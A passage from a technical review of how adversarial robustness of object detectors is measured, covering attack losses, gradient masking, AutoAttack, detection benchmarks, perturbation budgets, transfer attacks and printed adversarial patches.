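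|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ordinary | 18.6 | 33.7 | 22.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | robust | 25.5 | 40.5 | 29.3 |
| FCOS | ordinary | 17.7 | 33.9 | 16.6 |
| FCOS | robust | 25.2 | 44.4 | 24.0 |
| DN-DETR | ordinary | 18.4 | 43.6 | 17.5 |
| DN-DETR | robust | 27.7 | 43.8 | 27.4 |

The localisation attack is the weakest in every row, but no single loss is always the strongest. The classification attack does the most damage to Faster R-CNN, while the class-weighted attack does slightly more to the other two detectors. If a tester used only the class-weighted attack, the Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone would seem 5.3 points more robust than the matching FCOS, but under the classification attack they differ by 0.3 points.

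A weak loss can also hide a real improvement. For DN-DETR, the robust backbone adds 9.3 points under the classification attack but only 0.2 under the localisation attack.

How damaging a loss appears also depends on the IoU threshold used for scoring. For the Faster R-CNN with a robust backbone, the gap between the classification and localisation attacks is 15 points at a threshold of 0.5 but only 1.9 points at 0.75 (15.1 against 17.0). Many boxes that the localisation attack shifts still overlap their objects enough to count as correct at 0.5, but not at 0.75.

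### When the gradient misleads

All these attacks depend on gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines gradient masking as any defence that works by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for example because it is tiny, noisy or points the wrong way. Designers can mask gradients without meaning to, and the adversarial images still exist even though the usual search cannot find them.

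Very confident predictions are one cause. For a classifier, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. The network computes p from raw scores called logits. As Croce and Hein show, the gradient of this loss is

∇CE = (p − 1)∇z + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where z is the logit of the true class, and the sum runs over the other classes with their probabilities pᵢ and logits zᵢ. When p is close to 1, every term is close to zero.

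If the logits for three classes are 5, 2 and 1, and the first class is correct, then p is about 0.94 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it makes the other two probabilities so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds them to zero and p to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein tested a published classifier whose accuracy was 81.3 per cent on clean images and 79.7 per cent under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, which suggests near-perfect robustness. When they attacked it with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, accuracy fell to 41.2 per cent. SSD's classification loss is also a sum of cross-entropies, so an overconfident detector could likewise seem more robust than it is.

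Several signs can reveal masking. *Fortified Networks* (2018) lists three:

- An attack without access to the model does more damage than a white-box attack.
- PGD fails on some images even with an unlimited budget and many steps. With no limit, an attacker could replace the whole image, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.

*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found the first sign in two classifier defences, where gradient-free attacks did better than a standard set of strong attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found the second in a defence called Adversarial Interpolation. The 2022 paper also treats a very large gap between accuracy under a single-step attack and under the strongest available attack as a warning, because such a gap suggests that the gradient at the original image doesn't give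 the attack a useful direction.

RobustDet would have triggered this last warning only after someone had run the stronger attack. With steps of size ε, one step and twenty steps gave much the same score. Whether RobustDet masks gradients at all is also debatable, since ordinary gradients produced damaging images once the steps were small enough. It may be closer to a defence that had learned to recognise one style of attack.

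The best step size also depends on the model. Across 43 classifiers, Croce and Hein found that PGD with momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, most often worked best with a step size of ε/4. But on some defences that mask gradients, 2ε worked best, perhaps because large steps can jump across regions where the gradient is useless. On one spiking detector, a network that computes with discrete pulses, a stronger search even did less damage than a weaker one.

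### Do transformer detectors need a different loss?

Detection transformers (DETRs) work without NMS and use attention layers that let every part of the image influence every other part. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) notes that many detector attacks target region proposals or anchors, which are preset candidate boxes. DETRs have neither, so these attacks are much less effective on them, and surviving one is weak evidence that a DETR is robust.

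Ordinary losses still work well when an attacker computes them on the DETR itself. In Li and colleagues' tests, an undefended DN-DETR fell from 61.9 AP to 0.2 under the classification attack and to 6.4 under the localisation attack. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, also found DETRs highly vulnerable to classic attacks that use only the class predictions. So ordinary losses do not seem to give weak gradients on undefended models.

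DETR refines its predictions through a series of decoder layers, so an attack may still miss some of the possible damage if its loss is computed only from the last layer. Nazeri and colleagues first take one small step against the classification loss. They then run a longer search that adds the classification loss at the output to box-position and overlap losses from every decoder layer. They report that this works better on COCO, with less visible changes to the images.

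*Give Me Your Attention* (2022) optimises an adversarial patch against a different internal target, the attention computation in the first encoder layer, where features from the convolutional backbone enter the transformer. The paper describes this transition as especially brittle because the backbone produces very large values. It compares these patches with ones optimised on cross-entropy.

Results from attacks that follow the total loss should also be read with caution when the detector is a DETR, which makes its predictions through a set of learned queries. *Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou and Zhang, 2023) found that one main query receives most of the gradient flow, so such an attack might concentrate on that query and leave others alone. The paper did not test this, but it would be easy to check by attacking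 the queries separately.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, takes most of these choices away from the tester. It consists of four attacks on classifiers with fixed settings.

The first two use Auto-PGD (APGD), a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size was not halved then. After halving, it returns to the best image found so far. With a budget of ε = 8, the steps begin at 16 and can shrink below 1, so the search explores widely at first and later refines a good candidate.

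One APGD attack raises the cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this is

DLR = −(z_true − z_best other) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

where the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 5, 2 and 1 the loss is −3/4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/400, which is the same, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that pushes the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.

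The third attack, FAB, also tries nine target classes and looks for the smallest change that moves an image across the boundary into one of them. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Using several attacks mattered because their results could differ widely. On one model with a clean accuracy of 93.5 per cent, accuracy was 89.5 per cent under APGD with cross-entropy, 35.8 per cent under Square Attack and zero under APGD with targeted DLR. The targeted DLR attack was within 12 points of the strongest of the four attacks on every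 model, while each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

Their comparisons also separate the effect of the loss from that of the step size. These are average accuracies over the 43 classifiers, where the margin loss is the best wrong logit minus the true one:

| Search | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84 | 50.42 | 50.47 |
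| APGD | 54.00 | 49.46 | 48.53 |

Compared with a sensible fixed step size, adjusting the step size automatically lowers average measured robustness by 1 to 2 points. Replacing the cross-entropy loss lowers it by 4 to 5 points. These averages don't show the effect on broken defences, where either choice can determine whether the defence appears robust.

Li and colleagues did not run AutoAttack on detectors because it would be slow and some of its attacks are specific to classification. AutoAttack's settings allow up to 1,900 gradient steps per image and another 5,000 queries from Square Attack, whereas their three attacks needed 60 gradient steps in total. FAB and the DLR loss assume that an image has one correct label, which does not hold for detection.

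They therefore borrowed only the fixed step size of ε/4. APGD's rule for changing the step size requires only a loss, so testers could apply it to a detector's losses without redesigning it. Any attack gives only an upper limit on worst-case robustness, so the scores of about 20 for MTD and similar defences might fall further under an attack that uses this rule.

### Automated tuning

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes the attack settings for each model, whereas AutoAttack uses the same settings for all of them. It builds on FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's decision. FMN shrinks the allowed perturbation when it succeeds and enlarges it when it fails. One run therefore shows how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows, while a PGD run gives the accuracy at a single budget.

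HO-FMN combines three losses with several ways of taking and scheduling steps, which gives 12 versions of the attack. For each version, it runs 32 trials of the remaining settings, such as the initial step size. It spreads the first 8 trials over the possible values and selects the other 24 using a statistical model of the results so far. The best settings are those that give the smallest median perturbation. Mura and colleagues tune on one set of images and test on another, so the selection does not bias the reported score.

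One study tested 12 classifiers that already ranked among the most robust available. The best tuned attack lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than FMN did with its default settings. It also beat the better of two APGD attacks on 10 of the 12 models, but by at most 1.4 points. Tuning one version took about 263 seconds on the study's hardware, while a single run of the attack took 7.5 seconds. Careful tuning therefore seems to make a modest difference against defences that have already survived strong attacks.

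Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automate the choice of attacks with a method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that cause the most additional misclassifications per extra step. They built one set for each of two norms and applied them unchanged to 45 leading classifier defences. They found a lower accuracy than anyone had before on 29 of these defences.

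Reproducing a result requires more than the attack's name. The AttackBench benchmark compares attacks while allowing each the same maximum number of model queries. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results for 102 attacks on nine classifiers. For each attack, AttackBench records how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. It then builds a best-known curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each budget. An attack's optimality score measures how closely its own curve follows the best-known one, with 100 per cent for a perfect match.

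In AttackBench, APGD from one software library scored 90.9 per cent on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and APGD from another scored 26 per cent. Cinà and colleagues say that such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two papers that report "accuracy under APGD" could therefore have run tests of very different strength. AttackBench doesn't cover detectors, but detector papers use similar shorthand, such as "PGD-20", which leaves out the step size and the loss.

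### Have newer evaluations fixed the problem?

Lébé and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adversarial training for detectors is still usually tied to a particular attack goal, budget and loss, which may limit how well it works against other attacks.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the broadest recent re-evaluation of detector defences, used 13 methods to make patches against 11 detectors and measured how well each defence preserved the detection of people. With Zmask, AP averaged 56.7 over all detectors and attacks but was only 6.4 in the worst case. PAD had a slightly higher average than NAPGuard (76.1 against 75.9) but a lower worst case (41.0 against 46.9).

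The paper describes these tests as white-box and worst-case, but the patches were optimised against the undefended detectors. The paper also tested adaptive attacks, which substantially bypassed the existing defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, though Carlini and colleagues' warning about averaging over randomness applies to them too.

Some newer papers do test their own defences this way. *AdROD* (2026), which defends detectors for automated driving, tries two adaptive attacks. The defence checks whether several models disagree about an object, so one attack adds a loss that makes a set of stand-in models agree. That is a harder test than the one RobustDet faced. But the defence's designers still chose the attacks themselves, as Dong and colleagues did for RobustDet, and it took an outside group with the released weights to find that a step of 2 was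 enough against RobustDet.

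## How do benchmarks of whole-image attacks set their configurations?

A benchmark applies one set of rules to many detectors, so its makers, not the designers of each defence, choose the attack. Four large benchmarks cover whole-image attacks, which may change every pixel slightly, and their rules have little in common.

In 2020, Chow and colleagues ran their own TOG attacks alongside three older ones. In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues gave every attack the same small number of attempts. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) describes one benchmark for segmentation models, which label every pixel, and another for detectors. The second, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors in 4,087 evaluations. The most recent comparison, by Winter and colleagues, mostly runs each attack with the settings its inventors published. It leaves out adversarial patches, which are visible by design and need other measures of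 size.

| | Chow and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | DetecBench | Winter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | white-box and transfer | white-box and transfer | white-box | white-box and transfer; EBAD also reads the victim's loss |
| Budget | 8 of 255 for TOG | 10 of 255, except for patches | 8 of 255 | each attack's default, plus other values of ε for EBAD and CAA |
| Search | 10 steps for TOG, over 30 for two older attacks | 10 queries, or 1 | BIM and PGD, 20 steps of 2.55 | each attack's default |
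| Scoring | mAP, plus a success rate for each type of failure | percentage fall in mAP | mAP | mAP at IoU 0.5, plus separate localisation and classification scores |
| Main images | PASCAL VOC and COCO | COCO | COCO | PASCAL VOC 2007 |
| Aggregation | each attack separately | each attack separately | lowest mAP | each attack separately |

Winter and colleagues merge all classes into one when they compute their localisation score, so a wrong label doesn't lower it. Their classification score is the share of real objects for which the most confident well-placed box has the right label.

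Only DetecBench summarizes its results by taking their minimum. Nguyen and colleagues mention both the mean and the worst case as ways to combine attacks, but they report each attack separately.

### The same attack at different strengths

Before 2024, papers differed in almost every setting. Nguyen and colleagues list attacks tested on full datasets, subsets and private video, some scored with mAP and others with metrics the attacks' inventors created. Some attacks targeted all classes and others only one. Several papers allowed between 5,000 and 100,000 queries to the detector, and the original DPatch, a patch attack, used up to 200,000 iterations.

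Their remedy was to limit attacks to 10 queries, on the grounds that a defender could easily notice more. That makes sense when the attacker has to send images to somebody else's system. In a white-box test, though, a query is a gradient step on the attacker's own copy of the model, where no defender would notice it, so the limit only shortens the search.

It also changes which attack looks strongest. These are the mAP scores that Nguyen and colleagues measured for a Faster R-CNN, which scores 58.1 on clean images:

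| Attack | 1 query | 10 queries |
|---|---|---|
| EBAD, using the detector itself | 44.0 | 45.1 |
| TOG, vanishing | 44.8 | 40.2 |
| TOG, untargeted | 48.3 | 25.8 |

The order reverses completely. EBAD does slightly less damage with more queries. It tries to make the detector mislabel objects, not to lower mAP, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its average perturbation shrank from the full 10 to around 5 as the search went on.

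Tests of the same detector with the same attack and number of steps can still produce very different scores. On COCO, Chow and colleagues used 10 steps of untargeted TOG with a budget of 8 and reduced a YOLOv3's mAP from 54.16 to 3.52. Nguyen and colleagues also used 10 steps of untargeted TOG, with a larger budget of 10, on a YOLOv3 with the same type of backbone, but the score only fell from 52.8 to between 21 and 22. They had rewritten TOG for a different software library and warn that their results may differ from the original ones.

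### What DetecBench measures

DetecBench reports two numbers for each detector. The first, the Reliability Measure, is the detector's mAP under white-box attack. DetecBench runs PGD and BIM (the basic iterative method) for 20 steps each, with a budget of ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The step size is 0.01 on a 0–1 scale, or 2.55 on the 0–255 scale, which is close to the ε/4 that Li and colleagues found most damaging.

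BIM is PGD without the random start, so taking the lower of the two scores covers two starting points but only one step size and one loss. The paper uses 20 steps because the scores level off after about 10 and earlier work on other tasks had found 20 sufficient. RobustDet's scores had also levelled off.

The paper gives two reasons for using such generic attacks. First, specialised attacks often depend on a component that only some detectors have, so adapting them to all 61 would be difficult and possibly unfair. Second, the benchmark is meant to compare detectors with one another, which the paper says doesn't require each detector's true worst-case score. The paper acknowledges that generic attacks may miss weaknesses specific to detection.

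The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because a ranking can only be trusted if the search works about equally well on every model, and identical settings don't ensure that. In a segmentation example from the paper's appendix, Mask2Former seemed slightly more robust than the other models under the standard 20-step PGD attack. The researchers then ran 40 steps with a budget of only 2, and Mask2Former scored 0.35 per cent on the standard overlap measure, compared with 3.8 per cent for SegFormer. They concluded that Mask2Former was merely harder to attack, not more robust. A comparable check on the detectors would show whether the same effect explains any of their ranks.

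The second number, the Generalization Ability Measure, is the lowest mAP over 23 kinds of non-adversarial image corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, all at the third of five severity levels. Fifteen treat the image as flat, while the other eight use estimated depth to imitate effects such as fog or a moving camera more realistically. The benchmark had included two more corruptions, which imitate video compression, but the measure excludes them for all detectors because they took too much computing time on two.

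### When the lowest score stops being informative

Every detector scored very low on this second measure. The paper attributes this to three of the depth-based corruptions, fog and two kinds of motion blur, on which the detectors seem to fail completely. On most other corruptions their scores were reasonable, though well below their scores on clean images. The paper keeps these three in the benchmark because they are realistic, which is a fair argument if the question is whether a detector has any serious weakness.

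Using the minimum score across corruptions can distort comparisons between detectors. Suppose detector A scores 25 mAP on each of 22 corruptions and 1 on fog, while detector B scores 15 on each of the same 22 and 1.5 on fog. The minimum ranks B half a point higher, although A is far better on every other corruption and has a mean of about 24.0, compared with 14.4 for B. The paper says that the low scores "hardly allow" conclusions about how this measure relates to robustness under attack, yet its summary states that the two are not correlated, which such scores cannot establish.

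The paper also reports that its findings stay the same when it uses averages instead of minimums, but the appendix shows averages only as plots. For detectors, the relevant plot compares the mean over depth-based corruptions with the mean over flat ones and shows a strong correlation. It does not compare the mean with the minimum, so readers can't see how many detectors would change rank.

There is some evidence that the average helps predict how segmentation models perform on real images. Their mean score over all the synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, while their score on synthetic fog alone correlated only weakly.

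Attacks can also be so strong that they hide differences between models. With a per-pixel budget of 8, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, and the paper calls such attacks "simply too strong to analyze correlations". Under attacks limited by the L2 norm, which did less damage, models with better clean scores also tended to be more robust, a pattern that testing with only the per-pixel attacks would have missed.

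Score saturation occurs when a test is so hard that good and bad models get nearly the same result. The result is still correct, since a model that scores close to zero does fail under that threat model, but the scores can't be used to rank the models. Researchers who prefer typical-case measures use this as an argument for them.

The results of Winter and colleagues show a milder version of this effect in detectors. They took a YOLOv3 trained on COCO and further trained a copy on clean PASCAL VOC images, the kind used in the test. Both versions scored 75.8 on clean images. Under EBAD with ε = 10, the original scored 22.0 and the copy 48.7, a gap of 26.7 points. With ε = 50 the gap was 10.0 points, and under OSFD it was only 1.7, with scores of 6.6 and 8.3. Judged only by their lowest scores, the two detectors would seem about equally robust.

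### What does epsilon limit?

Using each attack's published settings saves computing time, which matters because these attacks are slow. On the graphics card that Winter and colleagues used, EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At those speeds, the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 would take about 23, 61 and 116 hours per configuration. TOG needed less than 2 seconds per image in tests by Chow and colleagues, on different hardware. Trying four step sizes would be quick with TOG but would occupy one card for almost three weeks with CAA.

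The drawback is that the published settings don't allow equal amounts of change, since ε caps the total change in EBAD but only each step in CAA, as described earlier. Winter and colleagues measured what the attacks actually did to the images:

| Attack and setting | Largest pixel change | L2 distance | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
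| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |
| OSFD on Faster R-CNN, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 7,708 | 0.17 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | 90.0 | 9,746 | 0.23 |

PhantomSponges adds one fixed perturbation to every image to make the detector report false objects, and its ε controls the L2 norm. The last column gives LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which estimates how different two images look to a person. It feeds both images to a network trained to classify photographs and measures how much the network's internal responses differ, so identical images score 0. The researchers informally judged perturbations scoring below 0.2 to be hard to see and those above 0.3 to be visible.

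With ε = 10, CAA changes some pixel values more than four times as much as EBAD does, yet the two attacks have almost the same L2 and perceptual distances, presumably because CAA makes its largest changes in only a few places. At these settings, YOLOv3 scores 12.3 mAP under CAA and 22.0 under EBAD, so CAA reduces accuracy more for roughly the same visible change. Taking ε at face value leads to the same conclusion here, but the OSFD results show that ε isn't a reliable guide in general.

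OSFD has the smallest maximum pixel change, at 7, but its perceptual distance on YOLOv3 is nearly double that of EBAD with ε = 10 (0.19 against 0.11 in the main text, with the first figure rounded to 0.20 in the appendix). Winter and colleagues take this as proof that the maximum pixel change is a poor guide to what people see. One reason is that the maximum ignores how many pixels change, so an attack that shifts every value by 7 can be more noticeable than one that shifts a few by 10.

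But the two OSFD figures also come from different versions of the image. OSFD resizes an image before attacking it, and the researchers measured the maximum change at that size. They then resized the image back before measuring the other distances. A typical PASCAL VOC photograph has about 500 by 375 pixels, or 562,500 colour values. If none of these values changed by more than 7, the L2 distance could not exceed 7 × √562,500 = 5,250, but the reported average is 8,256. The images must therefore differ from the originals by more than 7 in places once they are back at their original size. The resizing itself probably accounts for part of the perceptual distance.

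LPIPS may rate OSFD's changes as larger than people would, because OSFD distorts the features that a network extracts from an image and LPIPS compares such features, although in a different network. This can't fully explain OSFD's LPIPS score, since Winter and colleagues looked at the images and found the changes more visible than OSFD's maximum of 7 suggests. However, they did not run a study with viewers.

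Perceptual distance also varies a lot between images. For CAA with ε = 30, it averages 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the same setting gives barely visible changes in some photographs and obvious ones in others.

### Attacks that resizing undoes

Resizing is also why Winter and colleagues excluded AFOG, an attack designed for transformer detectors, from this benchmark. With a budget of 30, AFOG reduced a DETR from 80.3 mAP to 13.23, but the score rose to 66.56 when they resized the attacked images back to their original dimensions.

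Some attacks remain effective after the image is resized. Chow and colleagues computed TOG perturbations for a YOLOv3 at 416 by 416 pixels, where the detector scored 0.56. Its score rose to 14.93 when they shrank the images to 384 by 384 and to 25.26 at 352 by 352, still far below the clean score of about 83. The older attack RAP lost much more of its effect. A Faster R-CNN scored 4.78 under RAP at 600 by 600 pixels and 53.21 at 700 by 700. These tests favored the attacks, because the researchers chose the resizing method that best preserved the perturbations.

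Winter and colleagues also excluded TOG, because its untargeted attack transferred poorly between the two YOLOv3 implementations described earlier. The versions with a specific goal transferred no better. The vanishing attack, for example, left TOG's own implementation with 17.22 mAP and the second one with 66.87.

Leaving out fragile attacks makes sense in a benchmark of transfer, which Winter and colleagues were studying. It would be a mistake in a white-box worst-case test, where the tester should rerun TOG on the second implementation instead of reusing the old images. Nguyen and colleagues in effect did this when they attacked a YOLOv3 from the same software library on COCO, and 10 steps removed more than half of its mAP.

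Which AFOG result applies depends on whether the attacker can access the input before or after resizing. The figure is 13.23 for an attacker who can write directly to the detector's input, and 66.56 with this method for one who can only supply a file that the system then resizes. An attacker who knew about the resizing could include it when computing the gradient, and the attack might then be much more effective. The threat model should specify which access the attacker has, but none of the four benchmarks makes this a separate setting.

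### Why does DINO lose so little?

The benchmark's most striking result is for DINO, a recent transformer detector that scores 89.6 on clean images. The table shows the percentage of clean mAP that each of three detectors lost. The model in brackets is the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

| Attack | YOLOv3 | DETR | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, ε = 30 (YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) | 92.1 | 54.7 | 3.8 |
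| EBAD, ε = 30 (YOLOv3) | 74.5 | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| OSFD (YOLOv3) | 91.3 | 89.5 | 27.3 |
| OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | 70.4 | 93.4 | 15.4 |
| OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | 67.3 | 89.8 | 40.2 |

Every number in the DINO column comes from a transfer attack, computed without DINO's own gradients, while the YOLOv3 column includes attacks computed on YOLOv3 itself. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the difference. The last row supports this explanation. Their Mask R-CNN and DINO both use Swin backbones, and perturbations computed on that Mask R-CNN reduced DINO's mAP by 40.2 per cent. In their discussion, Winter and colleagues mention only the 27.3 per cent figure.

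They also conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to transformer-based detectors. But DETR, which is transformer-based, lost about 90 per cent under OSFD in all three versions, even though it was never the attacker's model. The resistance seems specific to this DINO, which has a very large backbone, rather than common to transformers.

A small loss under transfer attacks does not reliably predict a small loss in a white-box test. Nguyen and colleagues ran EBAD between all pairs of seven detectors. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.4 per cent of its mAP when the attacker used that same model, the largest white-box loss of the seven. It lost only 4.4 per cent on average when the attacker used one of the other six, the smallest transfer loss of the seven. Li and colleagues' white-box attack on DN-DETR, a detector closely related to DINO, reduced its mAP to almost zero.

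Some of DINO's advantage may still be real. DetecBench attacks DINO using DINO's own gradients, and it counts the version with the large Swin backbone among the few detectors that combine good clean scores with good reliability.

Transfer results also depend on which models the attacker starts from. In a further test by Nguyen and colleagues, a Faster R-CNN with a larger backbone lost 15.1 per cent when EBAD used two other detectors and 23.3 per cent when it used four. A version of Grounding DINO, a detector also trained on text, lost 4.1 and 6.1 per cent. Random noise of the same maximum size cost these detectors 5.3 and 2.5 per cent respectively, so the attacks did not harm Grounding DINO much more than noise did. The noise figure is easy to obtain and helps readers tell whether a low loss reflects a robust detector or an attack that hardly worked.

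The same caution applies to the defended detectors in the benchmark. Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images attacked with OSFD. It then scored 73.5 on clean images and 73.9 under CAA with ε = 10. Another version, trained on EBAD images, scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 under a weaker EBAD attack. A working white-box attack should not raise the score above the clean one, because it could always leave the image unchanged. The attacked test images were therefore probably computed on the original detector, so the defended detectors faced only a transfer attack. Their scores under OSFD, 69.1 and 49.4, may be a poor guide to how they would perform against an attacker who has the defended model's weights.

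## What counts as the worst case for a printed patch?

The attacks in these benchmarks alter a picture after the camera has taken it. Someone without access to the camera's data can still print a pattern and stick it on a stop sign, a jacket or a van. Such an adversarial patch is limited in size and position, but not in how much it changes each pixel. The attacker has little control over the distance, angle and lighting in which the camera captures it.

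The attacker picks the pattern, size and position of the patch, so a tester should look for the most damaging combination. But the camera on a car driving towards a stop sign records it from every distance along the road, and the attacker doesn't control those views. The tester has to decide whether to report the result for the most harmful view, an average across views or something in between. The usual training method already optimises a patch for its average effect across views.

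### Training a patch

To train a patch, the attacker pastes a square of random colours into a photograph, runs the detector and computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the patch's pixels alone. The attacker uses this gradient to change the patch slightly, then repeats the process with the next photograph. After many thousands of steps, the patch also works on photographs outside the training set.

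A pattern trained for one exact view often stops working when the view changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a remedy called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker draws random changes of view and averages the loss over them. For a patch p on a detector, the goal becomes

maximise E[ L(A(x, p, t), θ, y) ] over all patches p

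Here A(x, p, t) is the image x with the patch p pasted in after a random transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, and E is the average over images and transformations.

EOT optimises an average over views, so it may not produce the most damaging patch for any one view. Suppose patch A hides a pedestrian in 95 per cent of images taken at 5 metres and 5 per cent of those taken at 15 metres, while patch B does so in 60 per cent at both distances. Training on the two distances equally would favour B, which averages 60 per cent to A's 50, although A is more damaging at 5 metres. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object. An attacker can already change a patch's pixels without limit, so a wider range probably reduces the patch's success at each view instead.

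Printing adds further terms to the loss. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, minimise

L = L_s + 0.01 L_nps + 0.01 L_tv

where L_s is the detector's confidence that it sees a person. L_nps measures how far each patch pixel is from the nearest printable colour, and L_tv how much neighbouring pixels differ, which favours smooth patterns.

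The range of transformations is part of the threat model, and papers that use EOT choose it differently. Liang and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way and changed its brightness by up to 10 per cent. In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) rotated the patch for their print tests by up to 15 degrees, varied its width between 60 and 120 pixels to imitate distance, and changed its hue, brightness, saturation and contrast.

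### The dispute of 2017

Before EOT became common, it was reasonable to doubt that printed attacks on detectors worked at all. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, attacked a YOLO detector with three standard methods. They printed 100 cropped stop signs for each method on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For signs that small, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The table gives the percentage of signs that YOLO detected:

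| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| One large gradient step | 57 | 29 |
| 20 smaller steps | 29 | 27 |
| L-BFGS, a search for a small change | 34 | 33 |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres, but at 1.5 metres the altered signs were detected about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances and would read it correctly in most video frames. They wrote that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

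The evidence was thinner than the title suggests. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found only 28 of the 100 unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections to prevent, and each percentage point is a single sign. The paper also contains a counterexample, in which patterns made with one large step against a traffic-sign classifier worked better from further away. They cut recognition from 67 to 47 per cent at 0.5 metres and from 30 to 7 per cent at 1.5 metres, though with only 30 signs. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the classifier attack's coarser patterns. Distance therefore seems to make fine patterns ineffective, but an attacker can make coarse ones. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues optimised each pattern on a single image, without varying the view.

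Athalye and colleagues cited this work and answered its main question for classifiers. They made 1,000 altered images, each with a randomly chosen wrong label as its target, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shift, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4 per cent of these views. They then 3D-printed a turtle with an adversarial texture and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. The attack was less successful on a printed baseball, which the classifier labelled as espresso, the target, in 59 photographs and correctly in 10.

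A classifier is built for images of a single object, whereas a detector has to find the object first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued from this difference and showed that stop signs that fooled a classifier did not fool the standard detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN. The classifier tests had used images cropped to the sign. To fool a detector, a pattern would have to work despite changes in scale, angle, lighting and the position of the bounding box, and the paper found "currently no evidence that such patterns exist".

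Two months later, in December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, who had written the July paper with one other researcher, produced the evidence themselves. Their *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) describes patterns that fool both detectors across video sequences and also work as physical objects, although they need large changes. *ShapeShifter* (2018) then attacked Faster R-CNN with openly altered stop signs. According to the paper, a person would probably notice the alteration but would still see a stop sign.

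The fullest reply came from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*. Their target, YOLO v2, divides the image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes in each, so a sign that moves across the frame passes from one set of boxes to another. They therefore added random changes of position, size and perspective to the training and minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any of the boxes. They made a poster that covers the whole sign and a pair of stickers that cover part of it, then filmed both from up to 30 feet (about 9 metres) away. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which the detector failed to recognise the sign:

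| Attack | Detector | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | YOLO v2 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Stickers | YOLO v2 | 85.0 | 63.5 |
| Poster, trained on YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN | 85.9 | 40.2 |

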